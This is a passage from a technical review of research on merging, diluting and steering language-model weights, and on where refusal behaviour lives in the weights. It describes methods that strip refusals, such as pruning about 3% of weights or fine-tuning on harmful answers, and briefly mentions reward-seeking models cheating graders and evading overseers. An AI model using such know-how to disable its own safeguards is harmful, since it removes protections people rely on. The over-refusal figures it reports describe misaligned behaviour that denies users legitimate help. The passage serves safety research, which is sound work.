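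This account explains the straight-line average less well, because that method halves both changes whatever their size. To test the role of size, the researchers retrained the refusal model on only 9,000 examples, which produced about 40 times fewer large weight changes. If the larger change had been overwriting the grading skill, shrinking it should have restored some of that skill. But the straight-line average graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly, slightly fewer than before. DARE-TIES was the only method to improve, and only to 20.0%. It refused just 29.2% of jailbreaks, about the same as the original chat model.

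Another explanation is that halving the grading model's weight change is enough to remove the grading skill, so its margin would be gone at a coefficient of 0.5 even without a second model. Averaging the grading model with the original chat model would test this, but Choudhary and colleagues don't report such a merge. They suggest rescaling the two weight changes to the same size before merging, which would test their own explanation more directly.

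The refusal results also fit the margin explanation. The original chat model refused 28.7% of jailbreaks, and full refusal training raised that rate by 59 points. The straight-line average kept 88% of the gain. In the 9,000-example version, training raised refusals by 48 points, to 77.0%, and the average kept only 62% of the gain, with a refusal rate of 58.8%. More refusal training seems to have pushed the model further past its threshold, so halving the change did less damage. This is some of the most direct evidence that a developer could make refusals more resistant to dilution by training the model more heavily to refuse. The drawback is over-refusal, since the fully trained refusal model answered only 73.8% of harmless prompts. Training on fewer examples didn't avoid this problem, as the 9,000-example version answered only 69.1%.

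"Lost judgement" may also overstate the grading results. With four grades, guessing should get about a quarter right, but most of the models scored far below that. They probably weren't giving a valid grade, perhaps because they refused the prompt or answered it instead of grading it. A merged model might still represent how harmful a request is without outputting it in the expected format. Conversely, the grading model refused almost no jailbreaks, but it may have answered many of them with a harmless grade.

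Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the network by identifying which attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention component, each model needed for its task. The grading model needed 76 of its 104 heads and the refusal model needed 63. After merging, between 49% and 65% of the heads that grading had needed were still necessary for the merged model, but it could no longer grade. Heads can thus stay in use after they have stopped doing their original job, so a developer can't confirm that a disposition survived by checking which parts of the network are still active.

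The original model in these experiments was a chat model, so the merges diluted only what the two fine-tuned versions had added, not its existing safety training. The experiments also covered only one small model and one pair of tasks, and the two versions were always merged in equal shares.

### Merging back toward an aligned model

Fine-tuning a chat model for a new purpose often weakens its refusals. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) proposes averaging the fine-tuned weights with the weights from before fine-tuning. This requires no extra safety data, which is useful because developers seldom release the safety data they used for the original model, and public substitutes are usually worse. Across several tasks and models, averaging reduced the loss of safety and also improved performance on the new task.

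This is the same operation as dilution with a different endpoint:

toward the chat model: base + (chat − base) + β × (fine-tuned − chat)

toward the base model: base + α × (chat − base) + α × (fine-tuned − chat)

Here β is the share of the later fine-tuning that remains. Averaging toward the chat model shrinks only the later change that damaged its original safety training, while averaging toward the base model also shrinks the safety training itself.

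For example, suppose the refusal margin is −3 for the base model and 1 for the chat model, and fine-tuning the chat model on medical records lowers it to −0.5. If the margin changes linearly with the weights, averaging the fine-tuned model's weights equally with the chat model's gives a margin of 0.25, so the merged model refuses again. Averaging them equally with the base model's gives −1.75, which is further from refusing than the fine-tuned model was. This is why safety can recover in one experiment and fall in another, as it fell on ToxiGen when *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* mixed in base weights.

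A related method, MergeAlign, works when the specialised model never had safety training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) applies it to versions of Llama-3-8B specialised for medicine and finance. These specialists and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained separately from the same base model. For each specialist, MergeAlign subtracts the base weights from the specialist and from the Instruct model, then adds both differences to the base at full strength.

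The safety test used 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, and another model judged whether the answers were safe. The merged medical model gave safe answers 99.67% of the time and scored 61.33 on medical benchmarks. Preference training scored lower on both measures, with 81.46% safe answers and a medical score of 59.75 when it trained only a small set of added weights, and 89.55% and 58.58 when it trained all the weights.

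Thakkar and colleagues also tried SLERP between the specialist and the Instruct model. The merged model did about 10% worse on safety benchmarks but similarly on medicine and finance. They suggest that interpolating all the weights caused interference. A simpler explanation may be that a midpoint between the two models keeps only about half of the Instruct model's post-training delta, while MergeAlign keeps all of it.

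If so, this comparison roughly measures dilution. The SLERP model was about equally far from the specialist and the Instruct model, so it probably kept about half of the Instruct model's post-training delta. It also kept most of that model's safety, which is more encouraging than the sharp early drop in ToxiGen scores. But the merged model also contained part of the specialist's changes, and the judge counted any harmless answer as safe, even one that rambled. The researchers didn't test how inclined the model was to pursue goals.

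The method made a Qwen2.5 coding model safer with little effect on its coding, but it made a Qwen2.5 mathematics model worse at both mathematics and safety. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is very sensitive to changes in weights. So adding an aligned model's full post-training delta doesn't guarantee safety if the specialist has moved too far in other directions.

Song and Zheng still consider it an open problem to merge medical models without weakening their safeguards. A medical model also has to be accurate and express appropriate uncertainty, and testing whether it avoids harmful answers doesn't measure either of these.

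Developers can also decide layer by layer how much to restore. Roy and colleagues describe SafeMerge, which compares the direction of a specialist's weight change in each layer with that of a safety-aligned model's change. It keeps the specialist's change where the two are similar and substitutes the safety model's change where they aren't. In their LLaMA-3 8B comparison, SafeMerge had a toxicity rate of 11.8%, about half that of the plain average. They also list a rate of 10.5% for MergeAlign, but credit that method to Hammoud and colleagues and describe it as tuning the proportions on safety data, so it is unclear whether they tested the simple sum that Thakkar and colleagues proposed.

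### Whether reinforcement-learned behaviour lasts longer

Developers teach refusals with supervised examples, preference training and reinforcement learning, in a mix that varies between models. People suspect that outcome-based reinforcement learning also creates agency. Olmo 3 had largely learned to refuse before its reinforcement learning began. If behaviour from reinforcement learning survives merging better than behaviour from supervised examples, diluting a model like Olmo 3 might remove its refusals before its agency, which would defeat the purpose of diluting it.

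In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning by training a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B with each method on each of five tasks. They then merged pairs of models trained by the same method and measured how much of its original score each model lost, averaged over the models it was merged with.

| Task | Supervised, plain average | Reinforcement-learned, plain average | Supervised, TIES | Reinforcement-learned, TIES | Task included in warm-up |
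|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −16% | −3.9% | −8.3% | −2.0% | yes |
| Coding | −7.4% | −5.9% | −4.1% | −2.0% | yes |
| Instruction following | −23% | −6.2% | −25% | 0% | yes |
| Logic puzzles | −65% | −56% | −58% | −24% | no |
| Ranking documents | −2.3% | −2.3% | −2.7% | −4.7% | no |

Models trained with reinforcement learning usually lost less performance when merged than models trained with supervised learning. With TIES, this held on mathematics, coding and instruction following for three reinforcement-learning algorithms, and for base models with 3, 8 and 24 billion parameters. With plain averaging, the operation closest to dilution, the reinforcement-learned models lost an average of 17% over the five tasks. Ren and colleagues report a 22% loss for the supervised models, but the five scores they list imply about 26%.

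They give three reasons. First, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, to which it already assigns fairly high probability, so the weights need to move less than in supervised training. On mathematics, the weights changed by 6.50 after supervised training and by 0.78 after reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the model's own answers changed them by 2.36, so the source of the answers accounts for much of the difference.

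Second, the updates shrink as the model succeeds. Reinforcement learning scales each update by the advantage, which is the difference between an attempt's reward and the average reward. If an attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model succeeds with probability p, the average size of the advantage is at most √(p(1 − p)). This limit is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.3 at 90% and about 0.1 at 99%. Supervised training doesn't scale its updates this way, and they stay at full strength even after the model has learned the task.

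Third, reinforcement learning also trains models on failed attempts. When Ren and colleagues removed these failures from the updates, the trained models scored lower on mathematics, coding and instruction following, and lost more performance when merged.

These results don't show that behaviour learned through reinforcement learning would survive dilution better than behaviour learned through supervised training. In a merge, a smaller weight change is less likely to disturb the other model's skills, but dilution involves no other model. It multiplies every weight change by α, so a change of size 0.78 shrinks by the same fraction as one of size 6.50. Whether a behaviour survives depends on how far past its threshold the training pushed it, which can't be determined from the size of the weight change.

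The training setup raises another doubt. Before reinforcement learning, Ren and colleagues gave the base model supervised training on mathematics, coding and instruction following, apparently producing one shared checkpoint. If two models start from that checkpoint, averaging them preserves the weight changes from the shared training and halves only those each model gained from reinforcement learning. The supervised models started from the original base model, so averaging halved all the weight changes from their training. Moving a model's weights back toward the base model would also shrink the changes from the initial supervised training.

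The pattern of losses fits this explanation. With plain averaging, the reinforcement-learned models did much better on mathematics and instruction following, which were in the warm-up. They had no advantage on ranking, and they still lost more than half of their score on puzzles. The small difference on coding and the large advantage on puzzles with TIES fit less well, so the warm-up probably isn't the full explanation. But puzzle solving is the closest thing in these experiments to a skill that reinforcement learning taught without a supervised start, and it did not survive plain averaging well.

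Refusals learned from supervised examples can be durable. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, 88% of the gain in refusals remained when the weight change was halved. The amount of training and the model's starting point seem to affect durability at least as much as the training method does.

Ren and colleagues also measured only how well their models performed tasks. A skill and the inclination to use it can fade at different rates, as when the diluted Qwen3 4B model kept reasoning at length but solved fewer problems. A model could get worse at puzzles but still try to cheat, or it could stop cheating without losing skill. Neither group merged a model trained by reinforcement learning with one trained to refuse, so neither studied the two dispositions in the same network.

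## Whether safety has its own place in the weights

A developer who knew which part of the post-training delta carried a model's refusals could keep that part whole and shrink the rest. This is selective dilution, which divides the delta into pieces and gives each piece its own coefficient:

new weights = base + α₁ × piece 1 + α₂ × piece 2 + …

Dividing the delta into stage deltas requires intermediate checkpoints, which most developers don't release. With only the base and post-trained weights, a developer can still divide it by place (layer, component or individual weight) or by direction (patterns of change that each span many weights).

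It matters whether safety is localised and whether it is separable. A behaviour is localised if it depends mostly on a small part of the network, and separable if a developer can change it without changing other behaviours.

Suppose post-training changes only layer 9, moving its weights by 2 in one direction and by 1 in another. The model's refusal score is the sum of the two movements, 3, and its maths score is the first movement alone, 2. Undoing the first movement to remove the mathematical skill also cuts the refusal score from 3 to 1, even though refusal is perfectly localised in layer 9. Conversely, two behaviours could each depend on changes in every layer and still be separable, if the changes ran in different directions and each direction affected only one behaviour.

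### Small regions that refusals depend on

The best-known evidence for localisation comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They looked for the smallest set of weights in two Llama-2 chat models whose deletion would stop the models refusing. They gave each weight an importance score:

importance = |weight × gradient of the loss|

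The gradient measures how quickly the model's error on a set of examples changes as the weight changes, so multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. Wei and colleagues averaged this score over harmful requests paired with refusals, then over ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. They took the weights that ranked high for refusals and excluded any that also ranked high for ordinary instructions.

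Deleting less than 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights in this way made it comply with nearly every harmful request. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. A second method broke each weight matrix into 4,096 "ranks", simple patterns that add up to the whole matrix, and removed fewer than 100 of them (about 2.5%). One of these edits made the model comply with 71% of plainly worded harmful requests and left accuracy at 58%.

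When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that ranked highest for refusals without sparing the useful ones, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing only the most important rank lowered it to 38%. The weights that refusals depend on most are therefore also weights the model needs for ordinary language. Wei and colleagues had to exclude these shared weights, which left the 3%. The overlap was smaller in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers.

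This finding concerns where refusal is located in the weights, and it doesn't transfer directly to dilution. Setting a weight to zero erases the effects of both pretraining and post-training, while dilution moves the weight back toward its base value. A region can also be necessary for refusal without being sufficient. Deleting 3% of the weights breaks refusal, but keeping that 3% and diluting everything else might break it too.

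Wei and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to testing this. They froze the weights that ranked highest for safety and fine-tuned the rest of the model on harmless instructions, which is known to weaken refusals. After training on 50 examples, the model complied with 91% of harmful requests, whether they had frozen 48% of the weights or none. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the safety mechanism. Selective dilution would also hold one region fixed while changing the rest of the network, but it would move those other weights toward the base model rather than train them on new data. Other groups have reported that freezing a safety region preserves refusals, so the evidence is mixed.

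*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) looks for a different region, the weights a model uses to write harmful answers. Deleting the chosen weights sharply reduced harmful output under four kinds of attack. Deleting a random control set, with the same number of weights in each part of the network and the same spread of sizes, barely changed harmful output or general ability, so the effect depends on which weights are deleted. But the ability to write a harmful answer is different from the disposition to decline, and a developer would have to locate each separately.

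### Whether different prompts find the same region

If a region of the weights held a model's safety, researchers should find that same region whichever harmful requests they used to look for it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) call this convergent identifiability in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They tested four methods of finding safety regions, including the one Wei and colleagues used, on up to ten sets of harmful requests each.

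They measured agreement by dividing the number of weights that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one, so identical regions would give 1. With the importance score given above, agreement was between 0.28 and 0.46, depending on the model and on how large a region they allowed. With a second score, based on changes in each layer's output, it was between 0.55 and 0.72. For a method that selects whole layers, they couldn't identify a unique set of layers.

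Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. Their measure is strict, though, because a weight counts as shared only if all ten searches find it. Suppose ten regions of equal size share 80% of their weights, and the other 20% of each is unique. The shared part is 0.8 of a region and the union is 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8 regions, so the score, which is the shared part divided by the union, is only 0.29. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common. A score near 0.3 is therefore compatible with a substantial set of weights that every search finds, plus others that vary from search to search.

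In Llama-2-7B-Chat, excluding the weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions reduced agreement from 0.29 to 0.18, and from 0.62 to 0.16 with a method that selects whole rows or columns of a weight matrix. The most stable part of each safety region seems to be the part that also serves general ability, while the part specific to safety seems to vary more with the prompts. A developer who kept only the safety-specific weights at full strength might therefore preserve refusals of the kinds of request used in the search but lose others.

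### Copying safety training into another model

Deleting weights can only show which ones are necessary for refusal. To test which are sufficient, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied some of a safety-trained model's weights into a matching model without the safety training and counted refusals. This amounts to selective dilution with coefficients of only 1 and 0, where the copied weights keep all of their change from safety training and the others keep none.

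The researchers' main pair of models was RealSafe-R1-7B, which was safety-trained on about 15,000 examples, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, its counterpart without that training. The other pair was Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained version of it. The researchers used 30 harmful requests from each of three benchmarks and read every answer themselves.

| Weights copied | RealSafe: TwinPrompt | RealSafe: SGXSTest | RealSafe: AdvBench | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
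|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All feed-forward | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Feed-forward, layers 8–11 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Feed-forward weights carried far more refusal than attention weights in both pairs. In a later test of the RealSafe pair with 100 harmful requests, the refusal totals were 61 for feed-forward weights and 8 for attention weights. This agrees with Wei and colleagues, who found less overlap between safety and general ability in feed-forward layers. But networks of this design have several times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that. Part of the gap may reflect how much of the safety training each transplant included.

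The evidence on depth is weaker than it first appears. Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, each time choosing the block that most increased refusals. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, but a tie-break decided the two on SGXSTest. There, layers 8–11 tied with four other blocks in the RealSafe pair, and every block scored zero in the Llama pair. The tie-break favored the block with more safe answers that weren't refusals. In the 100-prompt test, layers 8–11 produced 13 refusals and the next best block produced 11. The pairs also differed in the later layers, with the second half of the network accounting for much of the refusal in RealSafe and almost none in Llama.

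The best block, layers 8–11, produced only 7 refusals out of 30 on TwinPrompt, compared with 19 for all the feed-forward weights. A small region can therefore be enough to break refusals, as in Llama-2, but the region needed to restore them, which is the one selective dilution requires, spans much of the network.

Adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes lowered refusals. On TwinPrompt, the RealSafe hybrid refused 24 requests with six blocks and 19 with all seven. On SGXSTest, the Llama hybrid refused 8 requests with six blocks and 4 with seven. Some of the other declines were only one or two requests and could easily be chance, because sampling was partly random. The larger drops suggest that the blocks interact. If so, a developer can't measure each block's contribution to the refusal margin and add them up, and keeping more of the safety training at full strength won't always make a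 model safer.

Copying the feed-forward weights also caused over-refusal. The RealSafe hybrid with those weights declined 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, compared with none when Zong and colleagues copied the attention weights instead. In the larger test, it declined 33 of 100, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid.

Zong and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, so the two models start at 30 and 0 by construction. They filtered the harmless requests in a similar way. If RealSafe had declined all 30 of those, then 11 is the number of its mistaken refusals that the feed-forward weights carried, rather than an ordinary over-refusal rate. On that reading, the weights carried both kinds of refusal, but a smaller share of the mistaken ones (37%) than of the proper ones (63%). The corresponding figures in the larger test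 are 33% and 61%.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is also not a base model, since it was distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 to imitate its reasoning. It therefore differs from RealSafe by a single stage of safety training, not by all of post-training. The experiment locates refusal within a change made almost entirely to produce refusal, which is easier than finding it among the changes from every other stage. The Llama pair may be closer to the real problem. The paper describes the safety-trained model as a fine-tuned version of Llama's Instruct model, so if the counterpart is the pretrained model, the copied weights also included general instruction training. Refusals were harder to localise in that pair, and single blocks transferred almost none.

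### Breaking the delta into directions

Searching for safety in particular parts of the network fails if safety is spread across the network in a recognisable pattern. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a pattern in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They started with the singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple parts. The post-training delta for each weight matrix becomes a sum:

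delta = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term responds to inputs in the direction v and pushes the layer's output in the direction u with strength σ. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. If post-training made a model safe by pushing hard in a few directions, those directions should appear among the first terms.

Ponkshe and colleagues then took a second weight change, made by fine-tuning the chat model further, and split it in two. Projection onto the k strongest directions keeps the part of the new change that pushes outputs in those directions and discards the rest:

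kept part = U U ᵀ × new change

where the columns of U are u₁ to uₖ. In two dimensions, if u₁ points along the first axis, projecting a change of (3, 4) keeps (3, 0) and discards (0, 4). The kept part has 9/25, or 36%, of the original's squared size, which they call its energy.

Keeping more of any weight change tends to preserve more of its effect, so the experiment needed two controls. One used k directions picked at random from the same weight change, and the other used directions from a random matrix. If the strongest directions were special to safety, projecting onto them should affect harmful learning much more than useful learning, relative to these controls.

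### Four tests for a safety subspace

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They projected both weight changes and added what was left to the chat model. They measured usefulness as accuracy on grade-school mathematics, and had another model rate the harmfulness of answers to dangerous requests from 1 to 5.

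Useful and harmful changes had the same share of their energy in the strongest directions, and no more than in random directions. But the part in the strongest directions affected behaviour more. The following table converts the scores into the share of each fine-tuning effect that remained with half of the directions kept.

| Model | Mathematics gain kept, strongest half | Mathematics gain kept, random half of the delta's directions | Harmfulness gain kept, strongest half | Harmfulness gain kept, random half of the delta's directions |
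|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

The strongest directions preserved more of both effects in every model. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, and that the directions aren't tied to safety.

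However, "equally" would be too strong. In Llama-2 7B, choosing the strongest directions instead of random ones preserved an extra 31 points of the harmful effect but only 10 points of the useful one. The harmful effect also benefited more in two of the Qwen models, but the difference was negligible in Llama-3.2 1B, and the useful effect benefited more in Qwen-2.5 7B. The mathematics scores moved so little that a change of 0.01 shifts some of these shares by 14 points, so any one row is weak evidence. The results rule out a clean safety subspace among the strongest directions, but these directions may still preserve the harmful effect somewhat more than the useful one.

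In the second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues tried to filter out harm. They fine-tuned the chat models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the weight change that lay in the strongest directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as much but accuracy less. They found no sign that the filtered models had lost general knowledge or begun refusing harmless requests, either of which could have made the harmfulness scores misleading.

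Safety may have been in directions that the first two experiments didn't single out, so the third experiment compared three weight changes: the mathematics change, the harmful change, and the step from the chat model back to its base, which is the direction that dilution follows. Ponkshe and colleagues scored the overlap between the main directions of each pair of changes, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (covering the same space). All the pairs overlapped more than random directions would. If there were a shared safety component, the harmful change and the step back to base should have overlapped most, since both make the model less safe, but the mathematics and harmful changes overlapped most.

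This may partly reflect how they made the changes. Both fine-tuning runs started from the same chat model and used the same settings, while the delta came from a company's much longer post-training. Two short runs from the same starting point might move the weights in similar directions whatever the model learns. Still, the result fits Bach and colleagues' finding, from harmless examples that damage safety, that fine-tuning can make a model unsafe without moving its weights along the path that dilution takes.

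The last experiment compared the main directions in a model's activations, rather than its weights, on mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts. The activations on the two harmful sets weren't always more similar to each other than to those on the mathematics problems. This seems to conflict with the single "refusal direction" that researchers had already used to switch refusals on and off in chat and base models. Ponkshe and colleagues reply that steering along a direction works within one model at particular layers, and doesn't establish that there is a stable subspace that affects only safety. Their measure could also miss a refusal direction, because it compares the directions in which activations are largest, and a direction can control refusal even when activations along it are small.

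They repeated the first three experiments with base models they had trained only on safe answers, hoping for a purer safety delta, and again found no separation. But this training hadn't made the models very safe, so the safety delta was weak and there was little for a method to find. Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own chat version scored 1.74. A version of Llama-3.2 1B trained with direct preference optimisation showed the same pattern.

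### Refusal examples that pull in one direction

Two papers from 2026, however, seem to support the idea that safety has its own place in the weights. Both study safety gradients, the small weight changes that would most quickly make a fine-tuned model safer. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different refusal examples push the weights in such similar directions that one general example can replace a whole batch. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that safety gradients occupy a few directions, while gradients for mathematics and code spread over many.

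There may well be a compact set of directions that makes a model refuse more, possibly because refusals resemble one another more than solutions to mathematics problems do. But those directions need not be separate from the ones used for other tasks. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* also reports that the safety and task directions conflict, so that learning a task pushes against safety. If learning a task undoes safety, the two changes must share some directions and point opposite ways along them, because small changes at right angles to each other wouldn't conflict in this way. The overlap score that Ponkshe and colleagues used doesn't depend on which way a change points, so it would count such a conflict as overlap.

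A gradient also describes only the next small step from one model, while the post-training delta is the sum of many steps. Even if every refusal example pushes the finished model's weights in the same direction, the company's original safety training may have moved them in different directions at different steps. Projecting the delta onto the finished model's safety gradient could therefore miss much of what that training did.

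### How refusal can be localised but not separable

The transplant and projection experiments divide the network in different ways, so their results don't contradict each other. Zong and colleagues copied whole blocks, which kept all the directions inside a block together. They could tell that a block mattered for refusal, but the only other effect they tested was over-refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same cut-off to every layer, so their main experiments couldn't show whether some layers mattered more than others.

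Ponkshe and colleagues combined the two approaches by repeating the first two experiments on ten layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B, projecting one layer at a time. Projection did not separate harmful learning from useful learning in any of them. If that holds in other models, refusal could depend heavily on a few layers and still share its directions with general skill inside each of them, as in the layer 9 example.

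Wei and colleagues found, in a single model, that the weights that mattered most for refusal also mattered for general ability, except for a small group that mattered mainly for refusal. Together with the shifting regions that Li and colleagues found, this suggests that refusal has a large, fairly stable part that it shares with general ability and a small specific part that is harder to locate.

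The easiest way to dilute selectively is to choose weights by their location in the network. A developer could keep the feed-forward weights at α = 1, dilute the attention weights, and measure how refusals change. The RealSafe results make this worth trying, although even with every feed-forward weight copied, that hybrid refused only 61 of the 100 requests its safety-trained parent refused. Intermediate coefficients might do better, since the attention weights would keep some of their change. Choosing by direction looks less promising, because nobody has found a set of directions in the delta that can be kept to preserve safety alone.

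### Usefulness is not agency

None of these studies measured agency. When they report that safety is entangled with "utility", "utility" refers to accuracy on general tests, ordinary instruction following or grade-school mathematics. These measure agency no better than IFEval does.

Safety's entanglement with usefulness is a serious problem for the defences that Ponkshe and colleagues had in mind, which try to filter harm out of later fine-tuning and keep the new skill. It is much less of a problem for dilution, because a developer who wants a safe and useful model that isn't agentic is happy to keep safety and skill together. In the layer 9 example, the developer could leave the shared direction at full strength, as long as agency doesn't use it too.

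Agency may depend on the same directions in the weights that have a large effect on every behaviour tested so far, because pursuing a goal over many steps takes planning and knowledge. In that case, keeping refusals would mean keeping much of the agency. But reward-seeking could be more like refusal, a fairly narrow disposition that governs what a model does with its skills. If so, it might have its own part of the weights, which a developer could dilute without touching refusals.

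Existing methods could test this. Researchers could train a chat model with outcome-based reinforcement learning on tasks whose graders can be cheated, and add the resulting weight change to the overlap comparison. They could also copy blocks from a reward-seeking model into its earlier checkpoint, then count refusals and attempts to cheat.

Until someone does, the nearest stand-in for agency is the reasoning habit that Wu and colleagues traced mainly to the feed-forward weights. Feed-forward weights also carried most of the refusal in the transplants, so dividing a network by component might keep or remove both habits together. Dividing it by depth offers a slightly better chance of separating them, because the reasoning habit needed changes beyond the first third of the layers, while the block that transferred refusals best lay about a third of the way up the network. These findings come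 from different models, though, and a developer would need to find both habits in the same one.

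## Removing one trained disposition and keeping another

Nobody has yet found a part of the post-training delta that encodes only safety. A developer can instead train a model briefly on one disposition, so that the resulting weight change contains little else, and then add or subtract that change. Developers who kept their intermediate checkpoints can also scale back the weight change from reinforcement learning while keeping the changes from earlier stages.

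### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* introduces a method called contrastive weight steering. To isolate sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the researchers gave a model standing instructions to be sycophantic and collected its answers to simple questions. They collected a second set of answers under the opposite instructions. They then removed the instructions and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, which gave two sets of weights, θ₊ and θ₋. The difference between them is the steering vector:

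w = θ₊ − θ₋

new weights = θ + k × w

Here θ is the original model or another model fine-tuned from it. A positive k makes the model more sycophantic, and a negative k makes it less so.

An ordinary task vector, θ₊ − θ, would include everything the first copy learned from fine-tuning, such as the subject and style of the answers. The other copy learned most of that too, so subtracting its weights instead of θ should leave mainly the sycophancy. If one weight rises by 0.05 in the first copy and by 0.03 in the second, the steering vector's value for that weight is 0.02.

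The researchers compared weight steering with activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. On questions unlike the training examples, weight steering controlled sycophancy better, especially when the model had to change the content of an answer and not just its tone. The researchers also steered models toward an "evil" persona and asked them to choose between ethical and unethical actions. Weight steering carried over better to direct multiple-choice answers. When the models reasoned first, activation steering more often produced reasoning that contradicted the final answer.

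Another experiment tried to repair a model's refusals after fine-tuning it on grade-school mathematics problems, none of which it should refuse. The researchers tested the model on harmful questions written like mathematics problems. They built a refusal vector from a narrow set of extremely harmful questions, and adding it made the model refuse more of the disguised ones. The model kept its gains in mathematics, though *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes the repair as partial. Activation steering with the same data didn't work. Mixing refusal examples into the original fine-tuning also generalised surprisingly far, so a developer who can still change the training data may not need the vector.

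Weight steering could change behaviour more than activation steering could before general ability declined. But the tests for side effects were narrow multiple-choice questions, which wouldn't reveal whether a model had become worse at long tasks.

A developer could build an agency vector the same way, by training one copy to pursue a task by any means available and another to stop at the limits of its instructions. Subtracting the vector wouldn't affect refusals if the two copies refused equally often. Unlike dilution, this method requires someone to write or recognise the examples. For this reason, the researchers doubt that weight steering would remove misalignment too subtle for people to detect.

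Researchers also used the vectors to monitor training. With a few exceptions, fine-tuning on data known to cause broad misalignment moved the weights in a direction closer to an "evil" vector than fine-tuning on control data did. Measuring this similarity could reveal a problem before anyone sees the model misbehave. It would probably miss a model that has no bad disposition in its weights but works out during a task that evading its overseers would help.

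### Safety vectors

The same approach can produce a vector for safety. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) point out in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* that RLHF and direct preference optimisation train helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the difference in weights between an unaligned model and an aligned one contains both. To better isolate safety, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions paired with helpful answers. The copy lost its refusals but should have kept most of its other abilities. The safety vector is the chat model's weights minus the copy's.

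Bhardwaj and colleagues' method, RESTA, adds half of this safety vector to a chat model that refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics, code, and general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English. When they trained all the weights, the share of unsafe answers on their 550 harmful questions rose from 2.2% to an average of 22.2%. Adding the vector lowered it to 4.7%, and task performance fell by about 0.5%. When they trained a small set of added weights instead, the vector lowered unsafe answers from 33.6% to 13.2%, and task performance fell by about 2.4%.

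The 100 questions used to build the vector came from the same 550 used in the test, which makes that test too easy. But on a separate set covering different topics, the vector lowered the rate of unsafe answers in the fully fine-tuned models from 10.6% to 1.5%, the chat model's original rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal.

*LSSF* (2026) argues that even this vector contains changes that suppress general ability. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues ran 128 harmful requests with safe refusals through the aligned model and found the directions in which each layer's output was strongest. They then kept only the part of the safety vector that pushes outputs in those directions. In the Llama-3.1-8B results below, the classification scores are accuracy, and the medical score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer.

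| Fine-tuning task | Task score: no repair | Task score: RESTA | Task score: LSSF | Harmful requests refused: no repair | Refused: RESTA | Refused: LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying news | 86% | 69% | 85% | 4% | 51% | 100% |
| Classifying questions | 63% | 25% | 64% | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| Answering medical questions | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 11% | 91% | 99% |

RESTA did much worse here than in its original tests. It worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where it raised refusals to 99% after the news task with no loss of accuracy. Its performance therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and settings.

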